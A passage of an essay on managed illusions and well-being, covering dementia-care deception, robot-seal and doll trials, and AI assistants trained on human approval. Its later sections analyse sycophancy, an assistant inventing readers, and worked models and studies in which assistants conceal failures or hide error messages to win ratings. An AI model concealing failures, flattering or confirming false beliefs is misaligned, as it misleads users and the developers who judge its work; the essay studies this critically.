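The gap, *g*, stops growing when the amount her results remove, *f* × *g*, equals the amount wishful thinking adds, *u*. At that point *g* = *u* / *f*. If *u* is 10 points and *f* is 0.2, as it might be at a chess club where she loses often enough to learn from it, the gap settles at 50 points. By the standard rating formula, she would then score about 43 per cent against players she believes are her equals, which is little cause for concern. Her overestimate might even keep her entering tournaments.

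Now suppose that she plays only against a program that secretly lets her win, and *f* falls to 0.02. The gap grows toward 500 points, at which she would score about 5 per cent against players she believes are her equals. If *f* is zero, the gap never stops growing. Ines's wishful thinking still adds 10 points a week, as it did at the club. The only change is that she no longer plays the games that used to correct it.

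The evidence that ordinary illusions are useful comes from people who could still lose a game or tell a joke that nobody laughed at, so we can't infer from it that a managed experience would be useful when it blocks feedback. A false belief also does most of its damage when a person acts on it. Ines, for example, might quit her job to play professionally.

A manager could prevent that damage too, by arranging every opponent and every tournament for the rest of her life, as the experience machine would. Her mistaken belief would then never lead her into trouble, and she would never suffer the humiliation of finding out. But he would have to prevent, without her help, all the trouble she used to avoid by correcting herself. Ruth's assistant manages only her post, so she might still act elsewhere on her belief that she has readers, for instance by paying a printer for five hundred copies of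 her collected poems.

### Adding people who really have control

The heat experiment compared two groups that had no control over the pain, one of which was deceived into believing it did, so it can't show whether believing in control is as good as having it. Testing that would require a third group that could really reduce the pain but received the same amount as the others, perhaps because its members had a working button they never needed. Suppose anxiety scores, invented here for illustration, averaged 35 in the group that knew it had no control and 20 in both the deceived group and the group with real control. That would suggest that believing in control reduced anxiety as much as having it.

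A hedonist would say that the illusion of control was just as good for people as real control. Nozick could accept every figure and still disagree. If the group with real control had averaged 15 instead, the hedonist could keep his view by saying that the deception was slightly unconvincing and that a better one would have removed the difference. As with Ruth's real and invented letters, measurements of this kind can't settle whether something real, here actual agency, is good in itself.

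The results are more useful for deciding whether to install a button that does nothing. They suggest that the button would calm people who never press it, and perhaps leave them more patient and better at arithmetic afterwards. Whoever makes the decision would also have to find out how many people will eventually need the button to work.

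## Trials and practice in dementia care

Some nursing homes have a bus stop, with a sign and a bench, where no bus ever comes. A resident who is determined to go home can wait there until the wish passes or somebody invites her in for tea. Other homes have imitation shops and whole streets. The psychologist Sven Lind recommends an "illusory world design" that draws on the resident's own life story.

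*Alzheimer's disease*, an article on the history and ethics of the illness, distinguishes this from the gerontologist Naomi Feil's validation method, in which carers mirror the person's feelings. When Nora asks where Tom is, her daughter could use validation instead of lying or telling her that he has died. She could say, "You must miss him," and ask how they met. According to the article, people with advanced dementia often still sense whether the person speaking to them is authentic. So Nora might believe that Tom is at work but still be uneasy about the way her daughter says it.

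Staff can also simulate a relative. In simulated presence therapy, they play the resident an audio or video recording in which family or close friends talk about happy memories they share with her. Abraha and colleagues' systematic review for Cochrane found three studies of this therapy, with 144 residents in all. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* reports that the reviewers could not conclude whether the recordings improved behaviour or quality of life. The recordings may still work, since three small studies could easily miss an effect. But a recording can't answer questions, so a resident who asked one might notice that her relative wasn't there. A program that imitates her daughter's voice could reply, which would make the illusion harder to detect, and we can learn little about the effects of that from studies of fixed recordings.

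### Lying in everyday care

Most managed experience in dementia care is created by lying and needs no equipment. An often-cited figure is that 96 per cent of care staff admit to lying. Staff call it therapeutic lying when the aim is to relieve distress. The lie is often a reply to a question like Nora's, from someone who believes that her dead husband is alive or that she still has a job to go to. Many of these questions express worry about another person.

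In 2006 Ian James and colleagues wrote guidelines for paid care workers, which FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying* summarises. Under these guidelines, staff should lie only in the person's best interests, for example to ease distress, and only after assessing her mental capacity. Each home should agree on what counts as a lie, including whether leaving something out does, and staff should communicate with the family. Lies to get someone to take her medicine, or to deal with aggression, need an individual policy in her care plan.

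Much depends on how "best interests" is defined, and the guidelines can't define it without taking sides between Dworkin and Dresser. The procedural rules are useful on either view, because when a lie is recorded in the care plan and the family knows about it, somebody other than the liar can question it. If the story about Tom makes Nora anxious at five o'clock, the evening aide can look up who started it and why.

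*Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (2013) reports a survey of practitioners in which about three quarters thought the guidelines could improve communication skills, but only half thought they gave an ethical guide to practice. Twenty respondents (69 per cent) said they had lied to someone who lacked capacity when they judged it to be in that person's best interests, and 19 had approved lies by carers. The numbers are small, and the people who told the lies also judged whether they were justified.

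The Joseph Rowntree Foundation commissioned and funded an inquiry into truth and lying in dementia care by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, which published its report in 2016. In *Is it wrong to lie to a person with dementia?*, the Mental Health Foundation argues that carers need to give much more thought to the values behind their support, especially because people with dementia are at high risk of wider mental health problems. Its 2014 review had found little agreement among carers, practitioners and people with dementia about whether deception was acceptable.

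### What people with dementia say about it

Day, James and colleagues (2011) studied how people with dementia themselves view carers' lies. Participants considered a lie acceptable if the carer told it in the person's best interests. Whether a lie met that standard depended on several things, including whether the person was aware of it and why the carer told it.

*Should I Lie?* reports a wider range of answers from focus groups with 14 people with dementia and 18 unpaid carers. Some thought lying was never acceptable, and others accepted it in certain circumstances. The participants with dementia said that carers should be guided above all by a person's right to be treated as a human being equal to all others. This is close to Nora's complaint against her sister.

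The conditions in *Telling a good or white lie* are stricter. People with dementia and their carers accepted a lie only from someone who knew the person well, told it with empathy, and wanted to relieve her distress. Nora's daughter could meet all three conditions, but a temporary nurse on her first shift could not, however kind she was, because she wouldn't know Nora well. A sham bus stop can't meet them either, because it deceives anyone who sits down, including a resident who would have hated it.

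People with dementia who can take part in a focus group can usually still understand what a lie is. Their answers are evidence of what they would want later, so the answers are most useful to those who think a person's past values still matter.

The awareness that Day and colleagues mention also matters in practice. If Nora notices the lie, she loses the comfort and learns that the person she depends on has been deceiving her. She may then doubt true reassurances as well. A carer deciding whether to lie has to consider how likely Nora is to notice, which may differ between her good and bad days.

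### The seal that didn't move

PARO is a robotic baby harp seal that Takanori Shibata developed in Japan. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby and has sensors for touch, light, sound and temperature. It moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, learns its name, and cries if nobody pays it enough attention.

Early trials had promising results, but a person usually led the sessions, so nobody could tell how much of the benefit came from that person's company. The choice of comparison mattered too. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a study in which 30 residents talked more to PARO, a robotic seal, than to a stuffed lion, but the two differ in more than the motors.

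Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) addressed both problems in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*. They recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 homes in Queensland, Australia, and randomly assigned each home to one of three conditions. In nine homes, residents got PARO for fifteen minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, they got the same seal with its robotic features disabled. The other nine continued with usual care. An assistant briefly introduced the seal, handed it over and left the resident to do as she liked with it. The researchers filmed the residents and recorded how much of the time they showed pleasure, anger, agitation and so on.

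Residents looked at the working seal more than at the disabled one (Cohen's *d* = 0.61, a medium effect) and talked to it more (*d* = 0.29, a small effect). Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

The results for mood are less clear. Over the ten weeks, the working seal improved pleasure by 1.12 points compared with usual care (*d* = 0.20). Its advantage over the disabled seal was 0.79 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 1.74. Moyle and colleagues describe the two seals as no different for pleasure, but the interval is also consistent with the motors producing the whole benefit. The trial does show that any average advantage of the motors for pleasure was small. The same is true of agitation, where the working seal did slightly better than usual care in video recordings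 (*d* = 0.12) but not detectably better than the disabled one.

Pleasure also changed over time. The table gives the average change during a session, compared with the fifteen minutes before it. (The residents in usual care had no session, so their figures come from an ordinary half-hour.)

| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working seal | +6.15 | +4.59 | +2.71 |
| Disabled seal | +0.65 | +2.97 | +1.52 |
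| Usual care | −0.47 | +0.46 | +0.53 |

In the first week, the working seal gave much more pleasure than the disabled one. By week 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and by week 10 the working seal gave less than half as much pleasure as at the start. Five weeks after the sessions ended, there was little sign of lasting benefit.

Both seals seemed to reduce the time residents spent with a neutral expression, by 3.09 points for the working seal and 3.58 for the disabled one. But the disabled-seal group already differed from usual care by 3.64 points before anyone had received a seal, so the toy may not have caused the reduction. Each person who coded the films worked on only one of the three groups, so if one coder had been quicker than another to see pleasure in a face, the difference would have looked like an effect of the seal. The coders did agree closely when the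 researchers compared them. Care staff rated agitation on a questionnaire and found no difference between the groups, but many of them didn't complete it, and the published changes in score cover only 209 of the 415 residents.

Residents with the working seal also showed more anger than those in usual care at weeks 1 and 5. When the researchers reviewed the films, they found that the anger came from a small group and was not directed at the seal. These residents were angry because PARO had interrupted what they were doing, because other residents kept handling it, or because an assistant had taken it away, not because they had discovered a trick. Taking the seal away is still a drawback of the arrangement, since someone who has grown fond of it can't keep it for longer than the schedule allows.

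### Dolls and foam cubes

Care homes have used dolls for decades, but Henderson, McConnell and Mitchell (2024) found only twelve primary studies from the previous ten years to include in their review, *Therapeutic Doll Interventions for People Living with Dementia in Care Homes*. In most versions of the therapy, staff offer a resident a lifelike baby doll and let her hold it, talk to it or ignore it.

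*Doll Therapy Intervention Reduces Challenging Behaviours of Women with Dementia* (Molteni, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 134 women in Swiss nursing homes. Half were offered a doll every day for thirty days, for up to an hour at a time. The other half were offered a foam cube with a velvety cover. The researchers scored problems such as agitation, anxiety and wandering on a scale from 0 to 144. The doll group's average score fell by 11.9 points from about 34, and the cube group's fell by 4.0 points. Staff distress about the women's behaviour also fell further in the doll group.

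The cube was a sensible comparison because it gave the other women attention and something soft to hold, but the scores could still have been biased. The psychologist who collected them didn't know which object each woman had, but relied on interviews with staff who did. The staff had also taken eight hours of classes on doll therapy, followed by monthly supervision, so they had reason to expect the doll to work. Blood pressure and heart rate, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, showed no significant difference. Neither did cortisol, a stress hormone, though the researchers got complete samples from only 45 women.

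The women's behaviour is harder to explain by the staff's expectations. In the last session, 41 of 64 women in the doll group caressed the doll, cradled it, talked to it or smiled at it. Of the 11 who had complained or worried when the nurse left them in the first session, only 2 still did so in the last. In the cube group, 7 of the 12 who had done so in the first session still did. A trained psychologist recorded this behaviour directly, but could see which object each woman was holding.

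Other trials compare doll therapy with standard care. Santagata, Massaia and D'Amelio (2021), in *The doll therapy as a first line treatment*, assigned 52 residents to dolls or to standard treatment. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Staff-mediated doll therapy in Chinese residential dementia care*, assigned six homes in Zhengzhou to routine care with or without a package in which staff introduce the dolls. These designs can show a manager whether the whole package helps, but they can't separate the effect of the doll from the effect of the extra attention.

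### Does the benefit depend on a delusion?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that robot pets benefit their owners only through delusion. If he is right, PARO, a robot seal, comforts a resident only because she thinks it is a living animal or believes that it cares about her. Ruth's enjoyment of her letters depends on a mistake of this kind. A trial could show whether the comfort PARO gives does too.

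Researchers in the Queensland trial didn't ask residents what they thought the seal was, but the assistants' script shows what residents were told. Moyle, Beattie and colleagues (2015) published the script in *Effect of an interactive therapeutic robotic animal on engagement, mood states, agitation* before the trial itself appeared in print. The assistants introduced both seals as "a companion animal" and never used the word "robot". They also explained that PARO "can move" and would respond to touch, which they would not normally need to say about a live seal. According to the trade publication McKnight's, critics had been asking since PARO arrived in the United States in 2009 whether staff should tell residents that it was a robot. The assistants in this trial avoided the question. Residents, or their relatives if they lacked capacity, had consented to the study, and residents also gave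 verbal assent at each session, but only to time with a companion animal.

If Sparrow is right, a more lifelike seal should do more good. PARO gave more pleasure than a still seal in the first week, and people looked at it more throughout the ten weeks, but the trial did not show that it improved mood more over that time. Sparrow's defenders could reply that a person with severe dementia may take a still seal for a live one, perhaps asleep. The dolls that the women in Switzerland cradled didn't move either.

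If Sparrow's premise is right, the people most likely to be deceived should also benefit most. Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, using data from the PARO group. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that residents with less cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because people with severe dementia may respond less to almost anything, including a real animal.

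In *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility*, therapists in one home describe residents' reactions to PARO, a robotic seal, as ranging from excitement to outright dismissal. One therapist said that some residents thought it was "a load of rubbish". Hung and Chaudhury (2019), in *It's My Buddy*, interviewed and filmed ten hospital patients with dementia. Their themes included the seal being "like a buddy" and "a conversation piece". Someone can enjoy a conversation piece without mistaking what it is. But *Using PARO, a robotic seal, to support people living with dementia* (Shoesmith, 2024), a small study of hospital patients, lists perceiving the robot as a live being as one way it might work.

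People's behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of what they believe. Molteni and colleagues think the women took the doll for a nurse's child, not their own, and that it therefore wouldn't revive grief about infertility or a lost baby. They didn't test this, and it would matter for a woman who had lost a child. In the cube group, one woman had begun to care for her foam cube by the last session. She may have thought it was a baby, but people also pat cars and talk to houseplants. People can also be somewhere between believing that the seal is alive and knowing that it is a machine. They may be pretending, half believing, or not considering the question.

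A better test would use two scripts. In half the homes, the assistant would say at every session, "This is a robot seal. It isn't alive, but it moves when you stroke it." In the others, she would call it a companion animal. Researchers could then ask residents whether the seal needs feeding, to see whether the wording affected what they believed. If the honest script worked just as well, there would be no reason to use the companion-animal script.

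Critics of Sparrow can dispute his conclusion without waiting for this trial. The seal is soft and heavy, it gives a person something to do with her hands, and visitors stop to ask about it. None of this requires her to be deceived. Similarly, the listener in Kraut's example could go on enjoying the Bach after learning where the music came from. A hedonist can add that comfort is good for her even if it comes from a delusion. Sparrow's claim is more convincing about companionship. A resident who values the seal because she thinks it is fond of her is wrong about the thing she values, whatever the trial finds. The seal could still be good for her as something to hold, even though it gives her only the appearance of a friend.

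### What a calmer afternoon doesn't measure

Staff in the Queensland trial completed an agitation questionnaire on how often a resident had shown each of 14 kinds of disturbed behaviour in the past two weeks. A woman who has stopped asking for her husband because she is content gets the same score as one who has given up. The Swiss scale is better at distinguishing them because it includes depression and apathy, but it also relies on what staff notice. Its separate distress score measures how the staff feel, so an improvement in that score is a benefit to the nurses, though a valuable one that may also lead to better care.

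Even an objective measurement can be ambiguous. Residents in the PARO trial also wore armbands that counted their steps, and *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* reports fewer steps by day and by night. Fewer steps at night probably mean better sleep, but fewer during the day may mean either that a restless person has settled or that someone who used to walk in the garden now sits with the robot.

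None of these scores measures whether Nora would once have objected to the arrangement, still cares about honesty, or trusts her daughter less than before. Researchers could measure some of this in a trial by asking residents, if they can still answer, whether they believe what the staff tell them. They could also record when a resident asks several aides the same question, which may be a sign of doubt.

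The choice of comparison also limits what the trials can show about benefit. Comparing PARO with usual care tests whether it does some good. Testing whether it is as good as the animal it imitates would require a live animal, and Moyle and colleagues list the lack of one as a limitation of their trial. (Smaller trials have compared PARO with a dog, but the researchers consider the early evidence unreliable.) Net benefit also depends on what else the resident could be doing. Moyle and colleagues say that PARO should not replace staff time and is best used when staff are busy. *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)* reports that homes are so short of staff that physical tasks often come before residents' emotional needs. If a resident would otherwise spend her three fifteen-minute sessions each week alone, PARO may well be the best thing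 available to her, but the managers who buy it also decide how many people to employ.

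## AI systems trained to please

To find out whether a robot seal pleased residents, researchers had to film their faces and code the films. Chatbot companies can simply ask people which of two replies they prefer, and they use the answers to train the system. This training can produce a chatbot that comforts people with falsehoods, even if nobody wants one. It could be how Ruth's assistant came to invent her readers.

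### How approval comes to favour comfort

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline the usual training steps. A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text. People then compare the model's replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a second program, the preference model, which estimates how much a person would like a reply. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score well with the preference model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now also train on artificial examples that follow written principles, but human ratings still play a central role.

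Suppose Ruth is one of the people who compare replies to train an assistant. One reply reads, "I sent your poem to nine magazines and have heard nothing." The other reads, "A schoolteacher in Leeds has pinned your poem above her desk." She prefers the second. If she could check and found that the teacher didn't exist, she would give that reply a very low rating, and the training would discourage such inventions. Since she can't check, the training rewards the assistant as much for inventing a reader as for finding one, and inventing one takes less work.

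Raters and users are often different people. If the raters couldn't check an assistant's claims, it may already tend to make things up by the time it reaches a user who can. If that user notices a false claim, the system will change only if her complaint reaches the people who train it.

An invented example shows when concealment pays. An assistant gets 100 tasks and fails at 30 of them. It scores 1 for each success, and also 1 for each failure that it conceals without the user noticing. An admitted failure scores 0. A concealed failure that the user detects scores −3, because she is angry about it. An honest assistant scores 70. If the assistant conceals every failure and users detect a share *d* of the concealments, it scores

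70 + 30 × [(1 − *d*) − 3*d*] = 100 − 120*d*.

| Concealments detected | Honest score | Concealing score | Tasks really done |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 10% | 70 | 88 | 70 |
| 25% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 40% | 70 | 52 | 70 |

Concealment raises the score whenever users detect less than 25 per cent of it. A developer who sees the score rise from 70 to 88 may think the assistant has improved, although it still does only 70 of the tasks. Concealment also weakens the reward for real improvement. An honest assistant that learns to do ten more tasks properly gains ten points, but a concealing one gains only four when users detect 10 per cent of concealments, and none when they detect nothing.

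The developer could punish concealment more harshly. If it deducts *k* points for each detected concealment, the system gains from concealing only when *d* is below 1/(1 + *k*). A penalty of 99 would therefore deter concealment even if users caught just over one case in a hundred, but no penalty would deter it if users never caught any.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general version of this argument. They start from a standard model of how people compare two outcomes. If a person values the outcomes at *v*₁ and *v*₂, the chance that she prefers the first is

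1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*v*₁ − *v*₂))),

where *β* measures how consistently she chooses. She is equally likely to choose either outcome if she values them equally, and almost certain to choose the better one if the gap is large. Earlier theory assumed that she sees everything that happened. Lang and colleagues assume instead that she sees only some evidence, forms a belief about what lies behind it, and judges by the value she expects.

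Suppose a real reader is worth 10 to Ruth and an invented one is worth nothing. She sees a letter and thinks it 95 per cent likely to be real, so she values the outcome at 9.5. If the assistant invented the letter, she has overestimated its work by 9.5. Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference policy, it increases this kind of error and looks better to the evaluator. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

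Now suppose Ruth is suspicious and thinks any letter has only a 10 per cent chance of being real. She would value a real reader at 1 instead of 10. The assistant could then improve its ratings by spending the week collecting signed statements and photographs from the one reader it has instead of looking for a second. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means reducing the evaluator's underestimate in a way that makes the outcome worse by her real standards.

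Their main theorem compares the policy that gets the best ratings with the policy that is actually best. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that neither policy is best by the other's standard. Under these assumptions, the top-rated policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. So if Ruth becomes more suspicious, she may get fewer inventions but more paperwork.

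Another experiment used a simulated assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the evaluator assigns some probability to the assistant having tried to install it, failed and hidden the failure. The assistant learned to hide errors when this probability was low and to install the package openly when it was high enough, and the switch came exactly where the theory predicted. The evaluator was also simulated, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't measure how suspicious real people are.

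A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could try to allow for them. Lang and colleagues did this in four small tests in which ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong behaviour. Their method found the right behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors, so no amount of feedback could reveal how much she valued each. Ruth's ratings have the same limitation. Invented letters look just like real ones, so she rates both the same. A developer can't learn from her ratings alone that she wants readers and not just letters, so he would have to ask her.

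Ruth's case is also harder than the ones in the theorem, because her assistant tells her how its own work has turned out. Lang and colleagues leave out systems that do this, such as one that manages a person's savings and assures him that they are growing when they aren't.

So far, Ruth's wishes have stayed the same. If a developer scores the assistant on her ratings over a whole year, the assistant can also raise its score by making her easier to please, as it did when it taught her to be content with filing numbers. Suppose that in January she would have given 8 out of 10 to a year with three real readers and 3 to a year of praise from the assistant. After a year of praise, she would give the readers 2 and the praise 9. A developer would conclude that praise was the right policy from the December ratings, but a mistake from the January ones. Collecting more ratings won't settle which to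 use, because both sets accurately reflect what she wanted at the time.

A later test by Sharma and colleagues gives some idea of what real preference models reward. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, for example by telling her what to do. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the best. This didn't reduce the share of replies that took over the user's judgement, or increase it by much. So also training for honesty may keep the problem from getting worse, but it isn't enough to remove it. The test didn't cover cases like Ruth's, where the truth is hidden from the rater.

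### Experiments with a flattering adviser

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people. The researchers first tested eleven language models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

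Three experiments with American participants followed. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the forum had blamed them, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the flattering reply relative to the critical one, on a seven-point scale.

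| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

After the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. Yet participants in all three experiments rated the flattering replies higher and said they were more likely to use the same adviser again. Training a chatbot on such ratings will make it more flattering.

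Some of these results are less surprising than they look, because there was no neutral adviser for comparison. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes the instructions for the live chat. The researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". We can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. People may also prefer flattery to condemnation but prefer a fair adviser to either. The researchers say they had trouble creating a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

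In the live chat, nobody had judged who was right. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the critical chatbot was the misleading one. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined quarrels, where forum users had at least judged who was right.

An unwillingness to apologise also doesn't necessarily mean lower well-being. Korva was better off eating meat although it was morally worse, and a man might similarly be happier without apologising to his brother. He might instead lose the relationship, but the experiments ended too soon to show this. The researchers told the live-chat participants that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned only after collecting their ratings. A second set of ratings after this explanation would have been a rough version of Sumner's test, since it would have shown how much of the participants' satisfaction remained once they knew the facts.

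### Companions

Unlike an adviser, who has to be right about something, a companion may only have to be pleasant company. According to the KQED radio interview *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)*, 4 per cent of American adults use AI for friendship, romance or other companionship. Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues analysed posts from an online forum for people with AI partners. They found nearly 60 per cent more posts about relationships that began by accident, for instance while someone was getting help with a draft, than about relationships that began deliberately.

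Members reported feeling less lonely and said their companions understood them. Pataranutaporn points out that people who were unhappy with an AI partner had probably left the forum, and that those who stayed may not want to post bad experiences. The posts are good evidence that some people find comfort in AI companions, but they can't show how common this is, or whether these people would have become less lonely anyway. To test whether companions reduce loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign lonely people to a companion or to an alternative, such as a weekly phone call from a volunteer.

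Pataranutaporn also suspects that the benefit may not last. He thinks that someone who replaces human relationships with an AI may feel better immediately but later find human relationships harder, though he says little is known about long-term effects. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI, but their well-being did not improve.

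Most members of the forum know that their partner is a program, so they aren't deceived in the way Ruth is. They worry that the company behind it might use the companion to advertise to them or steer them, and they worry even more about updates. When the company updates the model, the companion may behave differently, and some members feel that it has died or betrayed them. Users can leave at any time, but they can't stop the company from changing the companion.

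### Records of real use

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after a public backlash against the model's open flattery. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that training narrowly for short-term approval can undermine trust. They add that users complained again when the assistant became cold.

A person who reads only her own conversations may think she deserves the praise. She is more likely to doubt it when she sees strangers online getting the same praise for worse ideas. Many people who can't detect flattery on their own may therefore detect it by comparing their conversations with other people's, though only OpenAI could withdraw the update.

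Sharma and colleagues looked for less obvious problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. They used AI classifiers to find conversations that might give a user false beliefs, or in which she left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any of these kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

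Outright invention, which is what fools Ruth, was rare. More often, the chatbot confirmed a belief the user already had. Some users thought relatives or government agencies were watching them, and the chatbot replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". They then came back with larger suspicions and got the same response. In other conversations, the chatbot wrote whole messages for users to send to a partner, which they appeared to send unchanged.

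Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or made moral judgements that weren't their own.

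This pattern resembles the invented example of the 100 tasks, where approval stays high if the user doesn't notice a failure and drops sharply if she does. But the pattern partly follows from how the classifiers worked. They detected actions that went against a user's values by signs of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and someone who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs up. The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem and is more worrying. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them.

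The ratings can't show how users felt later, because each one covers a single conversation and the researchers didn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who regretted a message a month later would still be counted as satisfied. The low and high ratings also come from different conversations, so they can't show that anyone changed her mind.

The classifications are also only approximate. The main classifier came within one level of a human judge's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but there are only four levels, from none to severe. It could rate a mild case as moderate and still count as agreeing, and many of the published rates depend on that distinction. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe risks rose during 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the chatbot had changed, users had begun to confide in it more, or different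 people were giving ratings.

### Could these users have found out?

Few of these people are in Ruth's position. They know that they are talking to software, and they can close the window, ask a friend or try another chatbot. A user could also test the chatbot by describing a quarrel with her sister, then starting a new conversation and describing it as if she were the sister. If the chatbot takes her side both times, she will know that its support is little evidence that she was right.

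But people seldom run such tests. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, users rarely checked their beliefs against reality. Most looked for confirmation and built on it. Mistakes are also harder to notice when the question is personal. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, the user can look it up, but no reference book can tell her who was at fault in an argument at home.

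Cheng and colleagues found that telling people whether the adviser was an AI didn't protect them from flattery. Participants trusted the adviser less and rated its reply lower when they thought it was an AI, but the flattery changed their judgement just as much. They often described the flattering chatbot as fair or objective. According to the 2025 version of the paper, participants mentioned objectivity about as often whether the chatbot had flattered or condemned them. Many of them could not recognise a one-sided adviser from a single conversation.

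Most users are therefore like Ruth when she could cancel the assistant but has no reason to. A friend's blunt remark might give them a reason, but some users have fewer people who could make one. In conversations where users depended heavily on the chatbot, about a quarter of them seemed to have no functioning support from other people. Someone who gets all her second opinions from the same program is much more like Ruth when her assistant is her only source.

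The studies of chatbots mostly show what happens to people who could have found out but didn't. Some of the harm happened because they could act on what they believed. Nora can't act on what she hears about Tom by ending a marriage or emptying a savings account, so we can't assume that she would be harmed in the same way.

### Training for well-being instead

Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to switch it on. They could also choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks through problems with them, or one that challenges them like a coach. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it.

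Developers would need to train on something other than immediate approval. The cheapest option in the proposal is to score individual replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view. A more expensive option is to train a model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. The most expensive is to ask people days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, and to favour the kinds of conversation that lead to less regret.

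Waiting would help when users tend to discover the truth. Suppose a user has a 5 per cent chance each week of discovering each concealed failure. After one week, she has detected only 5 per cent of concealments, and in the example of the 100 tasks, concealment scores higher than honesty. After six weeks, she has detected about 26 per cent, and honesty scores higher. But waiting makes no difference if she has no chance of discovering the truth. Ruth, for example, would tell a researcher that she regretted nothing, whether the researcher asked after six months or six years.

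Training a system to minimize regret could reward the worst cases. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, so their conversations would count as successes on this measure. A longer period also gives a system more time to change what the user wants, and a person with lower standards may have less to regret. The proposal includes more accurate beliefs among the long-term outcomes to measure, but nobody can measure the accuracy of a belief by asking the person who holds it.

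Anderson and colleagues say that their proposal doesn't depend on any single theory of well-being. That may be true of the proposal as a whole, but a developer has to train on a particular score, which will favour some theories over others. If he uses mood, he treats Ruth as a hedonist would. If he uses a life satisfaction questionnaire, he relies on her own judgement, as Sumner does, but doesn't require her to be informed. She would probably score very well on both. If he counts readers, he sides with those who think the facts matter.

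The proposal must also avoid replacing flattery with interference. Sharma and colleagues argue that an assistant that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering her, however good its intentions. Anderson and colleagues answer that the user has the right to choose the mode and overrule it, though they admit that default settings and labels can still steer her. This is a reasonable answer for an adult of sound mind, but it hardly helps Nora, because someone else would have to choose the mode for her. And people who most enjoy being told they are right may be the least likely to switch on an assistant that disagrees.

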